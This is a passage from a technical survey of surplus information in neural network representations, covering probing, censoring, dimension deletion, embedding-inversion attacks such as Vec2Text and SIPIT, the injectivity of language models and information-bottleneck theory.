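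| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 76.2 | 58.0 | – | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Identity | Whether two faces share a photo | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

The loss in task accuracy from censoring varies a great deal. On tweets, adversarial censoring lowered accuracy on the author's age, the task, by 18 points and recognition of the author by only 4. On scenes, information-theoretic censoring lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced recognition of the scene type to 2.3 percent, below the 2.7 percent that a probe could reach by knowing only whether the scene was indoors. The scene encoder looks like an exception to Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress this kind of information, at least for the probes they tried.

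A low score after censoring may mean only that the attribute has become harder to extract. To test this, they trained their own encoder to predict the attribute, then trained a small network to convert the censored vectors into that encoder's vectors. This "de-censoring" step raised accuracy on faces after adversarial censoring from 30 to about 40 percent. The simpler attack had reached only 33.7 percent on the uncensored encoder, so that figure probably understates the information the uncensored encoder held. On scenes after information-theoretic censoring, de-censoring raised accuracy only to 3.1 percent.

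Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers available to anyone who has the whole model. Song and Shmatikov censored each layer of the gender classifier in turn. At the strongest setting, censoring the last layer lowered accuracy on gender by 0.9 points, while censoring the first layer lowered it by 45 points. Censoring also requires training examples that differ in the attribute, so it could not have removed race from the classifiers trained on a single race.

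Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, ask whether any method could leave only what the task needs. They measure how much a representation reveals about an attribute by an attacker's gain in accuracy:

gain = log₂ (accuracy with the representation / accuracy without it)

Doubling the accuracy is a gain of one bit. They measure usefulness for the task the same way, by the gain in predicting the label. They then prove that, if every label is possible for every input, the representation must leak at least as many bits about some attribute as it provides about the label. This holds even if the attacker already has the true label. If the input determines the label, this limit no longer applies, because the representation can then consist of the label alone.

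The theorem is a serious limit on privacy, but it does not show that surplus is unavoidable. When the labels are noisy, some of the information that a minimal representation must hold counts as leakage under the theorem, as it does under the common formula for superfluous information. The theorem's attributes also include every function of the input, so the one that leaks may not be anything a person would want to hide.

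Stadler and colleagues tested attributes that people might care about, using face photographs with 12 labels, such as smiling or having an oval face. For each label, they trained a classifier and then tried to predict other labels from its last layer. In every case, the leakage of at least one other label exceeded the representation's usefulness for its own task. Censoring the label that leaked most reduced its leakage, but they could always find another label whose leakage exceeded that usefulness.

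### Bird families would be easy if the encoder forgot the species

The charity that sorts birds into families doesn't need to know their species. Sevetlidis tested a very similar task on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, using 277 species from 40 families. He further trained ResNet-18, a general-purpose image encoder, to name only the family. One version represented each image with 512 numbers (wide) and another with 64 (narrow). For comparison, he trained other versions to name the species. The table shows how accurately linear probes recovered each label from the frozen encoders, averaged over five runs.

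| Encoder | Family, % | Species, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, wide | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Pretrained, no further training | 74.6 | 46.2 |
| Trained on families, wide | 78.9 | 42.9 |
| Trained on families, narrow | 82.3 | 31.5 |
| Trained on species, narrow | 76.9 | 51.5 |
| Trained on species, wide | 78.1 | 54.2 |

Every species had the same number of test photographs, so a probe given only the correct family could do no better than pick one species per family, for an accuracy of 40/277, or 14.4 percent. Probes on both encoders trained on families far exceeded this. The baseline is slightly too low if the encoder must also report probabilities, because a minimal representation would then contain the probabilities of all 40 families, which could help to separate some species.

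The encoders already contained almost all the information about species before the training on families began. That training lowered the probe's accuracy on species by only about 3 points in the wide encoder, but by 15 in the narrow one. The narrow layer was able to hold information about species, since the narrow encoder trained to name them reached 51.5 percent. Removing much of the information therefore required both a narrow layer and a task that ignored species, and even then a good deal remained.

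With a simpler task, the surplus can be too small for probes to detect. Sevetlidis also trained encoders on noisy measurements generated from the S and T of his finite example. S determines which label is more likely, and T, which has five values, determines by how much. A probe recovered S perfectly from a narrow encoder trained only to give the more likely label, but it recovered T only 20.0 percent of the time, which is chance. From a wide encoder trained on the same task, the probe recovered T 31.3 percent of the time. It recovered T slightly more often, 34.7 percent of the time, from a wide encoder with random weights, so the trained wide encoder probably held information about T because training had not removed it.

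### Deleting neurons until the task suffers

Researchers can also look for surplus by deleting parts of a representation and testing how well the task can be done with what remains. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, did this with two language encoders, BERT and XLNet. They joined the vectors from all 13 layers into one vector of 9,984 neurons and looked for a small set of neurons that kept at least 97 percent of the full accuracy. With BERT, tagging parts of speech took 290 neurons and dividing sentences into phrases took 750. Judging whether two questions meant the same took only 10, but for sentence-level tasks like this one they had first fine-tuned the encoder, which probably concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

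Dalvi and colleagues state that their count includes both neurons that are irrelevant to the task and neurons that duplicate others. Only the irrelevant ones can hold surplus. If a task needs only a coin flip S, nine of the ten numbers can be deleted from a vector that stores S ten times or from one that stores S and nine unrelated flips. The first vector has no surplus, while the second has nine bits. If an encoder instead packs all ten flips into a single number, the surplus is still nine bits, but deletion cannot reveal it because the task needs that number.

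To find duplicates, Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons whose activity was correlated across about 44,000 words and kept one from each group. This let them remove 85 percent of BERT's neurons without lowering average accuracy. But two neurons could be grouped together with a correlation of only 0.3, which means that either one accounts for 9 percent of the other's variance. So many of the deleted neurons were far from copies of the ones they kept.

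Later work on larger encoders gives similar results. Takeshita et al. (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the dimensions from the vectors of six text encoders, the largest built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The encoders kept 95 to 98 percent of their performance on classification. On retrieval, five kept at least 94 percent and the sixth kept 87 percent.

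Duplication between dimensions does not seem to be the main reason that deleting dimensions at random does little harm. When Takeshita and colleagues trained two encoders and tested them at intervals, the correlations between dimensions weakened as training went on, but the share of performance that survived random deletion stayed about the same. They then removed one dimension at a time and found that many removals improved the results. In one encoder, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions lowered the average classification score. They suggest that random deletion does little harm because it removes helpful and harmful dimensions together.

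This explanation is plausible but not yet well established. Removing a single dimension changed the average scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each dimension's effect was measured separately, not in combination with others. Information can also be spread over many dimensions without any two being strongly correlated. Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough random set of neurons in an image network did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. When they retrained the network with a narrower layer, a smaller share of its neurons could be deleted, so that share depends partly on how wide the designers made the layer.

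It also matters which directions are removed. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*

A 2026 paper studies encoders trained to match images with captions. It identifies certain directions in their vectors as noise, and removing these did not affect how well the encoders classified images. Removing the same number of random directions usually made classification somewhat worse, and much worse in one version of CLIP. The task therefore does not need the noise directions, but it would take a probe to establish whether they hold any information about the image.

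*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a task requires because it reduces both the number of dimensions and the number of bits used to store each one. Three text encoders kept at least 99 percent of their classification performance with less than 0.1 percent of the original storage. One of them, E5-large, produces 1,024 numbers per text. If each number originally took 32 bits, the compressed vector has fewer than 33 bits, so that much information was enough to classify the texts almost as well. The surplus is still unknown because the size of the original vector gives only an upper limit on the information it holds. Retrieval needed more storage than classification. At 0.01 percent of the original storage, none of the five encoders kept half of its retrieval score.

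The surplus varies just as much between tasks in language models that generate text. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final vector that Qwen 2.5 7B uses to predict the next word. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 71.8 to 70.9 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 76.6 percent to 4.5 or 1.1 percent, depending on which half they removed. Solving a GSM8K problem requires a long series of correct words rather than one correct choice among a few options.

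The encoder's output can also change with the stated task. Some recent text encoders take a written instruction along with the text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*

 

estimates how many independent directions such an encoder's vectors vary along. For one 7-billion-parameter encoder, the estimate was about 22 with instructions for classification and between 32 and 38 with instructions for retrieval or for comparing sentences. None of these large encoders was trained for a single narrow task, however, so the deletion results do not show whether a large encoder would keep as much surplus as the small gender classifier did.

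### Why there is no single percentage

The gain used by Stadler and colleagues puts several of the probe results on one scale. The baseline in the table is the accuracy a probe could reach by guessing or, for identity and species, by using only the task's answer.

| Encoder | Property | Probe, % | Baseline, % | Gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, past tense only | Tense | 82.8 | 50.0 | 0.73 |
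| Gender | Identity | 33.7 | 2.84 at most | 3.57 at least |
| Family, wide | Species within the family | 49.8 | 14.4 | 1.79 |
| Family, narrow | Species within the family | 36.6 | 14.4 | 1.34 |
| More likely label, narrow | T | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

For the two rows on species, Sevetlidis limited the probe's choice to the species in the correct family.

A larger gain does not mean that a larger share of the representation is surplus. Tense has only two values here, so its gain could not have exceeded 1 bit even with a perfect probe, while the gain for identity could have reached about 5 bits. One also cannot add up the gains for different properties of the same encoder. A person's identity largely determines their race, so adding those two gains would count race twice.

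A percentage would also need a total to divide by. For probes, the total would be everything the representation holds about the input, which no list of properties can cover. Deletion does supply a total, the number of dimensions, but dimensions are not units of information. The comparison between 82.8 and 82.9 percent for tense measures how much less decodable a property becomes when the task stops needing it, which in that experiment was hardly at all. It does not measure a share of a total.

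## How much of the original input can be rebuilt from its representation?

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Inversion doesn't require choosing a property, because the researcher trains or searches for a procedure that turns a representation back into the whole input, then scores how well the result matches the original. Much of this work concerns text encoders, because companies store the vectors these encoders produce, usually called embeddings, in databases to search documents by meaning.

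### Guess, compare and correct

The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It assumes an attacker who has a text's vector and can run the encoder on other texts, but cannot see the encoder's weights. A network trained on millions of texts and their vectors makes a first guess, which the attacker runs through the encoder. A second network then writes a corrected text using the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The attacker can repeat the encoding and correction for 50 rounds. In the strongest version, the attacker keeps several candidates in each round, choosing those whose vectors are closest to the target.

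In one example, the target was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and place of birth. The second guess corrected the year, the third corrected the day and the town, and the fourth restored a missing comma. The second guess's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target's, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The day, the town and the comma therefore depended on very small differences between vectors.

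Vec2Text exactly recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the vectors of GTR-base, a public text encoder. It corrects its guess at the text over repeated rounds, and most of its success came from comparing the guess's vector with the original's. A version that kept only one candidate recovered 52 percent of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, but only 4.2 percent when the correcting network was not given the vectors of its own guesses. Starting from random tokens instead of a sensible first guess made almost no difference.

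### What limits recovery

Two later studies tested the same method. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran the original inverters. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained new ones for two commercial encoders and GTR-base. In the table, ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small are OpenAI encoders, and mistral-embed is from Mistral.

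| Study | Encoder | Text | Exact matches, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0 |
| Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 94.0 |
| Morris and colleagues | ada-002 | Web, 32 tokens | 60.9 |
| Seputis and colleagues | ada-002 | Web, 32 tokens | 4.8 |
| Morris and colleagues | ada-002 | Web, about 81 tokens | 8.0 |
| Seputis and colleagues | ada-002 | Web, about 81 tokens | 8.1 |
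| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 9.0 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | mistral-embed | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 9.9 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 14.4 |

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly, but not because the vector is too small. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an 81-token text can be encoded in fewer than 1,400 bits, while ada-002's 1,536 numbers take up 49,152 bits at 32 bits each. Many of the inexact results were also close to the original. For 81-token texts, the average token F1 score, which measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, was 84 out of 100.

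The same encoder can look safe or unsafe depending on the attack. Seputis and colleagues recovered only 4.8 percent of the 32-token texts from ada-002 because the original inverter for that length was never released, and they had to use one built for texts of up to 128 tokens. The difference between 92 and 9 percent for GTR-base is probably also due to the attack, since Elaasar and Lopes trained their inverter on web passages instead of Wikipedia and allowed it only five rounds with one candidate each. A recovery rate, like a probe's score, is therefore a lower bound on what a vector reveals.

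How much can be recovered also depends on the kind of text. Elaasar and Lopes inverted vectors from text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions, 24.5 percent of general instructions and 9.8 percent of short pieces of computer code. Many of the health questions follow a common pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so the inverter may have relied on the vector for only a few words. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well it could predict the text without the vector. This is less of a concern with passwords, which have little grammar or meaning to make them predictable. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36 percent of easy passwords and 4 percent of hard ones from ada-002 vectors.

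Vec2Text needs a new inverter for each encoder, a requirement that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) removed in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. Their method uses an ordinary language model to generate continuations of a text and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target. A correction model then improves the wording. It is trained on results from one encoder but works for others. On 32-token web passages, token F1 was between 50 and 60, so the method recovered the gist more often than the exact words. They also tested the method without the correction model on emails from the energy company Enron, and a language model classified 82 to 92 percent of the reconstructions as leaking something about the original. This test was lenient because any information counted as a leak.

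Adding random noise to the vectors stops some attacks but not others. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate made document search only 2 percent worse but cut Vec2Text's score for matching word sequences (BLEU) to 13 percent of its original value. However, they had trained Vec2Text only on clean vectors. The same amount of noise hardly affected the zero-shot method. Ten times as much noise roughly halved that method's F1 scores but also ruined search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an inverter that first learns to remove the noise.

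Other defences have passed only narrow tests. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits, which lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by 24 to 68 percent on five collections and barely affected search, but they did not retrain the inverter on rounded vectors. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), zero-shot inversion failed on an encoder that produces one noisy vector for every four tokens, but an attack designed for such vectors might do better.

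### Different prompts almost surely have different hidden states

Inversion experiments cannot prove that a representation has lost information, since a better attack might recover it. There is, however, a proof that no information is lost in decoder-only language models, the kind behind most chatbots. These models predict each token from the ones before it. At every position in the prompt, each layer produces a vector called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, so the layers before the output layer act as an encoder and the output layer as the head.

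Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that such a model almost surely gives every prompt a different last hidden state. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the model is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
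- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts, *s* and *s′*. Let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state for *s* when the model's weights are θ, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts get the same state, or collide, exactly when h(θ) is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a few points on a line or a curve in a plane. For example, if a model had a single weight *w* and gave the two prompts the states *w* and *w*², the prompts would collide only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. A random *w* would almost surely equal neither value.

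So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts first differ at an early position, Nikolaou and colleagues set an attention head to copy information from that position to the last one. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that cause any collision also has no volume.

The weights that give two different inputs the same representation form a set with no volume, and the probability that training reaches this set remains zero after any finite number of steps. The proof shows that a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but doesn't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

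The theorem does not cover the rounding that real computers do, or the low precision and gradient limits that developers often use in training, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. The tested prompts are still a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

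The theorem doesn't cover image encoders or text encoders that aren't decoder-only, such as GTR-base. It may well hold for some of them, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem.

### Distinct does not mean recoverable

Badger (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. He froze several language models and trained decoders to rebuild the input from the last hidden state. With 512-token inputs, the decoders got 5.3 percent of tokens right for a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 5.6 percent for a small Qwen model. With 16 tokens, they got about 35 percent right. For smaller models that he trained on next-word prediction himself, accuracy at 512 tokens was 5.0 to 5.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent before the models had any training.

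The decoders could do much better when the encoder had been trained to reproduce its input. With these encoders, newly trained decoders got 34 or 77 percent of the tokens right on 512-token texts, depending on the architecture. A single vector can therefore hold much of a 512-token text in a form that a decoder can learn to read. Badger suggests that next-word prediction does not encourage models to preserve their input because they usually need only a few of the earlier tokens.

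Both results can be true because the theorem guarantees only that the states differ, not that they differ by much or that it is easy to work out which prompt produced a given state. Suppose an encoder represents each text as a single number, with the topic in the whole-number part and a serial number starting at the tenth decimal place. Every text has a different number, but a reader who sees only six decimal places learns only the topic. Even a reader with perfect precision needs a list matching serial numbers to texts to identify the text.

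In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) shows that if the smallest distance between any two states is *m*, errors smaller than *m*/2 cannot make two states equal, but larger ones can. In his tests on Llama and Qwen models, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits caused no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits caused a few. Among the prompts that were hardest to separate, the distance per differing token shrank as prompts got longer.

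The difficulty of decoding depends heavily on which states the attacker has. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then does the same for each later position. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 attempts, although there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. Badger's decoders had only the last state, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient exact recovery from that state alone as an open problem.

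Even with every hidden state available, exact recovery of the input depends on how much the algorithm searches. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different algorithm on 10-token prompts in GPT-2. It recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly at one setting and 97.5 percent with more steps and more candidate tokens.

Badger's own definitions allow for this. He distinguishes between a model being invertible on a finite set of inputs, which he says is true of practically all language models, and being invertible with a feasible amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 chip. His statement that language models' vectors contain "little" information is best read as meaning that decoders trained within that budget can recover little of the input.

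### Strict surplus no longer distinguishes encoders

If no two prompts share a hidden state, the state holds all the information in the prompt, and almost all of it is more than a narrow task requires. Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts and the task is a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common. The state holds log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits and a minimal representation for the task holds 1 bit, so the surplus is 18.9 bits. Every encoder that keeps the prompts distinct has the same surplus, including one with random weights.

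Next-word prediction under log loss may be an exception. A minimal representation for that task must distinguish two prompts whenever their ideal next-word probabilities differ even slightly, as they could for almost every pair. A model's actual output may reveal just as much about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, under the same assumptions.

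A count of strict surplus therefore shows nothing about what training did to the encoder. It is more useful to measure how accessible the information is to a particular reader. Usable information measures this for a chosen family of predictors. Inversion can measure it too, provided that researchers state the attacker's access, training data and computing budget.

### Stored vectors as personal data

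If the bird charity deletes its volunteers' written reports but keeps the reports' vectors for searching, the volunteers' names may still be recoverable. Morris and colleagues applied Vec2Text to hospital notes in which invented names had replaced the real ones. They recovered only 26 percent of the notes exactly but 89 percent of the full names, so a low rate of exact recovery is little reassurance about privacy.

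Morris and colleagues conclude that stored vectors need the same protection as the text they came from. Elaasar and Lopes similarly recommend access controls and retention rules suited to the source text. This seems right as a default, even though recovery from long texts is often poor. The charity cannot know which attacks will exist in a few years, and someone who copies the vectors now can wait for a better attack. Keeping the encoder private would help, since *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all the reconstruction attacks it surveys need either access to the encoder or leaked texts with their vectors. But many organisations use encoders that anyone can download or pay to query.

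Services may store a language model's hidden states to avoid repeating computations. If a service keeps the states for every position, the SIPIT algorithm can recover the prompt from them exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that these states should carry the same data-protection obligations as the prompt. They contrast their position with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which held that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerns traces of the training data in the weights, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

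In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to a single hidden state against an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed and tried to pick the right prompt out of a large set. None of the settings gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. Bell got a better balance by training a new model whose predictions depend on only a small part of its hidden state, though it predicted text somewhat less well.

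## Why does training leave information that the task does not reward?

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to reduce a loss. If the head ignores some direction in the representation, moving the vectors along that direction doesn't change the loss, so training can reduce the loss without removing the information stored there. Whether that information remains depends on what the encoder held before training, what else its developers trained it to do, and how it is built.

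### An ordinary loss does not charge for extra information

Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, works out how far an ideal predictor could compress its input. Like any minimal representation for log loss, the compressed input needs to keep only the label probabilities, which fit into K − 1 dimensions for K classes because they sum to one.

In one of his examples, the input takes four equally likely values and the label is 0 or 1. Label 1 has a probability of 0.9 for two of the values and 0.1 for the other two. An encoder that records only which pair the value belongs to holds 1 bit about the input and provides 0.53 bits about the label. An encoder that keeps all four values distinct holds 2 bits about the input but provides no more about the label, so the second bit does not change the best achievable log loss.

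Domb also states that, with unlimited data, any network trained for prediction will collapse onto at most K − 1 dimensions. This doesn't follow from the prediction loss alone, since the 2-bit encoder does just as well as the 1-bit one. It would follow from a loss that also charges for information about the input, such as the information bottleneck objective:

minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the penalty, and β sets the weight given to each bit of information about the label. Training a classifier with log loss alone corresponds only to the second term.

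Even a system built to compress data can keep more information than its training objective requires. In *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) studied codecs, which compress data into a message and then decode it. They used small photographs in 100 fine classes, grouped into 20 coarse ones. They trained some codecs to preserve only a network's outputs for the coarse classes, and others to preserve its early features. Neither kind used the fine labels. When they retrained a classifier on the decoded features, it recovered the fine classes equally well from both kinds, to within one percentage point.

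### Where the surplus comes from

Much of the information that a task does not reward is present before training starts. Random layers scramble their input without erasing much of it, which is why probes do well on untrained encoders. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) measured how much information layers hold about their input in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which keeps that information finite. In the runs they plot, a layer's information about the input was highest after the first pass through the training data and lower at the end, so these layers did not need to learn extra information to end up with some.

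Pretraining can add more information that a later task does not need. A language model has to predict words that depend on tense, topic, names and style, while a head trained later may need only one of these. Some image encoders learn without labels, for example by predicting the representation of one view of a picture from another view. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same vector, so developers often add a term to the loss that spreads the vectors out. Domb argues that spreading them evenly is sensible when the later labels are unknown, because it favours no particular prediction. The pretraining loss then rewards information that a given downstream task will not need.

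Training can also mix irrelevant features with useful ones. *Feature contamination* (2024) proves that neurons in a simple nonlinear network learn background features unrelated to the label along with the useful ones, and that linear networks do not.

Suppose the charity's photographs of herons and finches have equally green backgrounds. Training a neuron to respond to herons roughly adds heron pictures to its weights and subtracts finch pictures. In a linear neuron, the green from the two groups cancels. A neuron with the common ReLU activation function outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and its weights then receive no update. Once the neuron outputs zero for most finches, training subtracts little green, and the green from the herons accumulates. *Feature contamination* reports the same effect in a deep image network, using pictures with added background colours unrelated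 to the labels.

A wide layer has room for information that the task does not require. By Domb's bound, naming one of 40 bird families requires at most 39 dimensions. Even Sevetlidis's narrow family encoder, which kept much less information about species than his wide one, had 64 dimensions.

### What removes information

A bottleneck sets a firm limit on information only if it restricts the number of distinguishable states. Ten binary neurons can hold at most 10 bits, regardless of training. Regularisation limits information less reliably. Nothnagel and Geiger varied weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks the weights during training. Stronger decay tended to reduce the information about the input on a synthetic task and on colour photographs, but the effect was less clear on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one design for the digits, stronger decay left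 more information about the input and lowered accuracy.

Long training can remove information through neural collapse. If developers keep training a classifier after it gets the training examples right, the last-layer vectors within each class may converge on a single point. A complete collapse would leave only the class, with no information beyond what classification requires. One of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks came close. Its last hidden layer had ten binary neurons, which allow 1,024 patterns, but after training on the ten digits it held only slightly more than the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify a digit. The patterns had mostly merged into ten, and the network was 96.8 percent accurate.

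Binary neurons can give different examples exactly the same representation, whereas continuous vectors can move very close together and still remain distinct. Neural collapse describes the last layer, and earlier layers may keep differences that the last layer has nearly lost.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a classifier trained on a single domain, such as satellite pictures, inevitably discards the features that identify the domain. Every training picture is a satellite picture, so these features cannot help the classifier distinguish forests from rivers. According to their theorem, the classifier's representation will hold zero information about the domain features if these are independent of the class features.

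The proof assumes that training minimises the information bottleneck objective, which explicitly penalises information the task does not require. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary training removes this information. The sentence encoders trained only on the past tense are a counterexample to the general claim, since probes could still detect tense in them.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring whether detectors could recognise pictures from outside the training data. The table shows results for DINOv2, a general image encoder, averaged over ten single-domain collections. Each figure is the false-positive rate, in percent, at a true-positive rate of 95 percent. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95.

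| Encoder | Detector | Pictures from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nearest neighbours | 0.9 | 79.7 |
| Fine-tuned on one domain | Nearest neighbours | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuned on one domain | Energy | 37.3 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuned on one domain | Mahalanobis distance | 18.5 | 62.5 |

Fine-tuning made other domains much harder to recognise and new classes somewhat easier. But all the detectors did far better than chance on other domains, so the fine-tuned encoders kept some information about the domain. The last two rows also show how much the result depends on the detector. The energy detector uses the head's outputs, while the Mahalanobis detector uses the features and accounts for how much they vary in each direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly and that a detector may use it inefficiently.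 Their results are good evidence that single-domain training makes domain features less accessible, but not that it deletes them.

### Do networks first fit and then compress?

The best-known argument that training by itself removes information the task does not need comes from Naftali Tishby and his colleagues. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) built on a 2015 proposal by Tishby and Zaslavsky. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, they tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the label during training. Their main networks had up to seven small layers, took 12 binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer.

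Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input and ended close to the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. Each update uses only a few examples, and once the error is small, the random differences between updates outweigh their average direction. The weights then move randomly among settings with low error, which they argued erases details of the input. They believed this was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

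In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed whether the phases are general, what causes them and whether they are linked to good performance on new data. They first objected to how the information was measured. The true information about the input is infinite in networks like these, so the estimates relied on dividing each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. The neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

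Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and we estimate information by sorting its outputs into bins. With a weight of 0.1, inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 0.10 and 0.20, which fall into different bins. With a weight of 5, both outputs are above 0.999 and fall into the last bin. Weights usually grow during training, so the information estimated from the bins falls, even though the two outputs are still different numbers. ReLU does not flatten out for large positive inputs. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Other ways of estimating information gave similar results.

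Computing each update from the whole training set removes the randomness proposed as the cause of compression, but the tanh networks compressed just as before. Compression also did not reliably accompany good performance on new data. Some linear networks performed well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on less data compressed while overfitting.

Saxe and colleagues found that training can remove irrelevant information. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still fitting the useful ones. Its total information about the input showed no compression phase, so measuring only the total can miss the removal of irrelevant information.

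Later studies have found compression in more kinds of network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2019 study that found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information, and a 2023 study that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) instead tries to fix the theory by reformulating it in terms of synergy, the information that features provide only in combination.

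Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem of infinite information by using binary neurons, but with 10,000 test images they could trust their estimates only for layers of up to about ten neurons. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. Most of those trained with weight decay ended with at least 25 percent less information about the input than at their peak. However, the correlation between the remaining information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and design. One reason is that a network can compress by losing useful information as well as surplus information.

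*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern in language models much like the original one. Representations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model first gained information about the text before and after each position, then slowly lost information about the preceding text. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not compress properly. Across 47 models, those with a higher ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text tended to score better on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52).

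Conklin and colleagues estimate information from how the vectors' directions spread out, and they consider at most four tokens of context. They do not claim to measure the true entropy of the representations. Vectors for similar contexts can be close together without being identical, so these results are compatible with the proof that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states.

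The original theory no longer holds as a general account of deep learning. Compression is common, but its timing and size depend on the network and the measurement, and it does not reliably improve performance on new data. In continuous networks, compression is best understood as a change in the distances between representations.

### Accurate classifiers that keep the whole image

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that an image classifier need not discard anything before its final step. Their network splits the representation into two halves, *a* and *b*. Leaving out some rearranging of the numbers, each block computes

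new a = b
new b = a + F(b)

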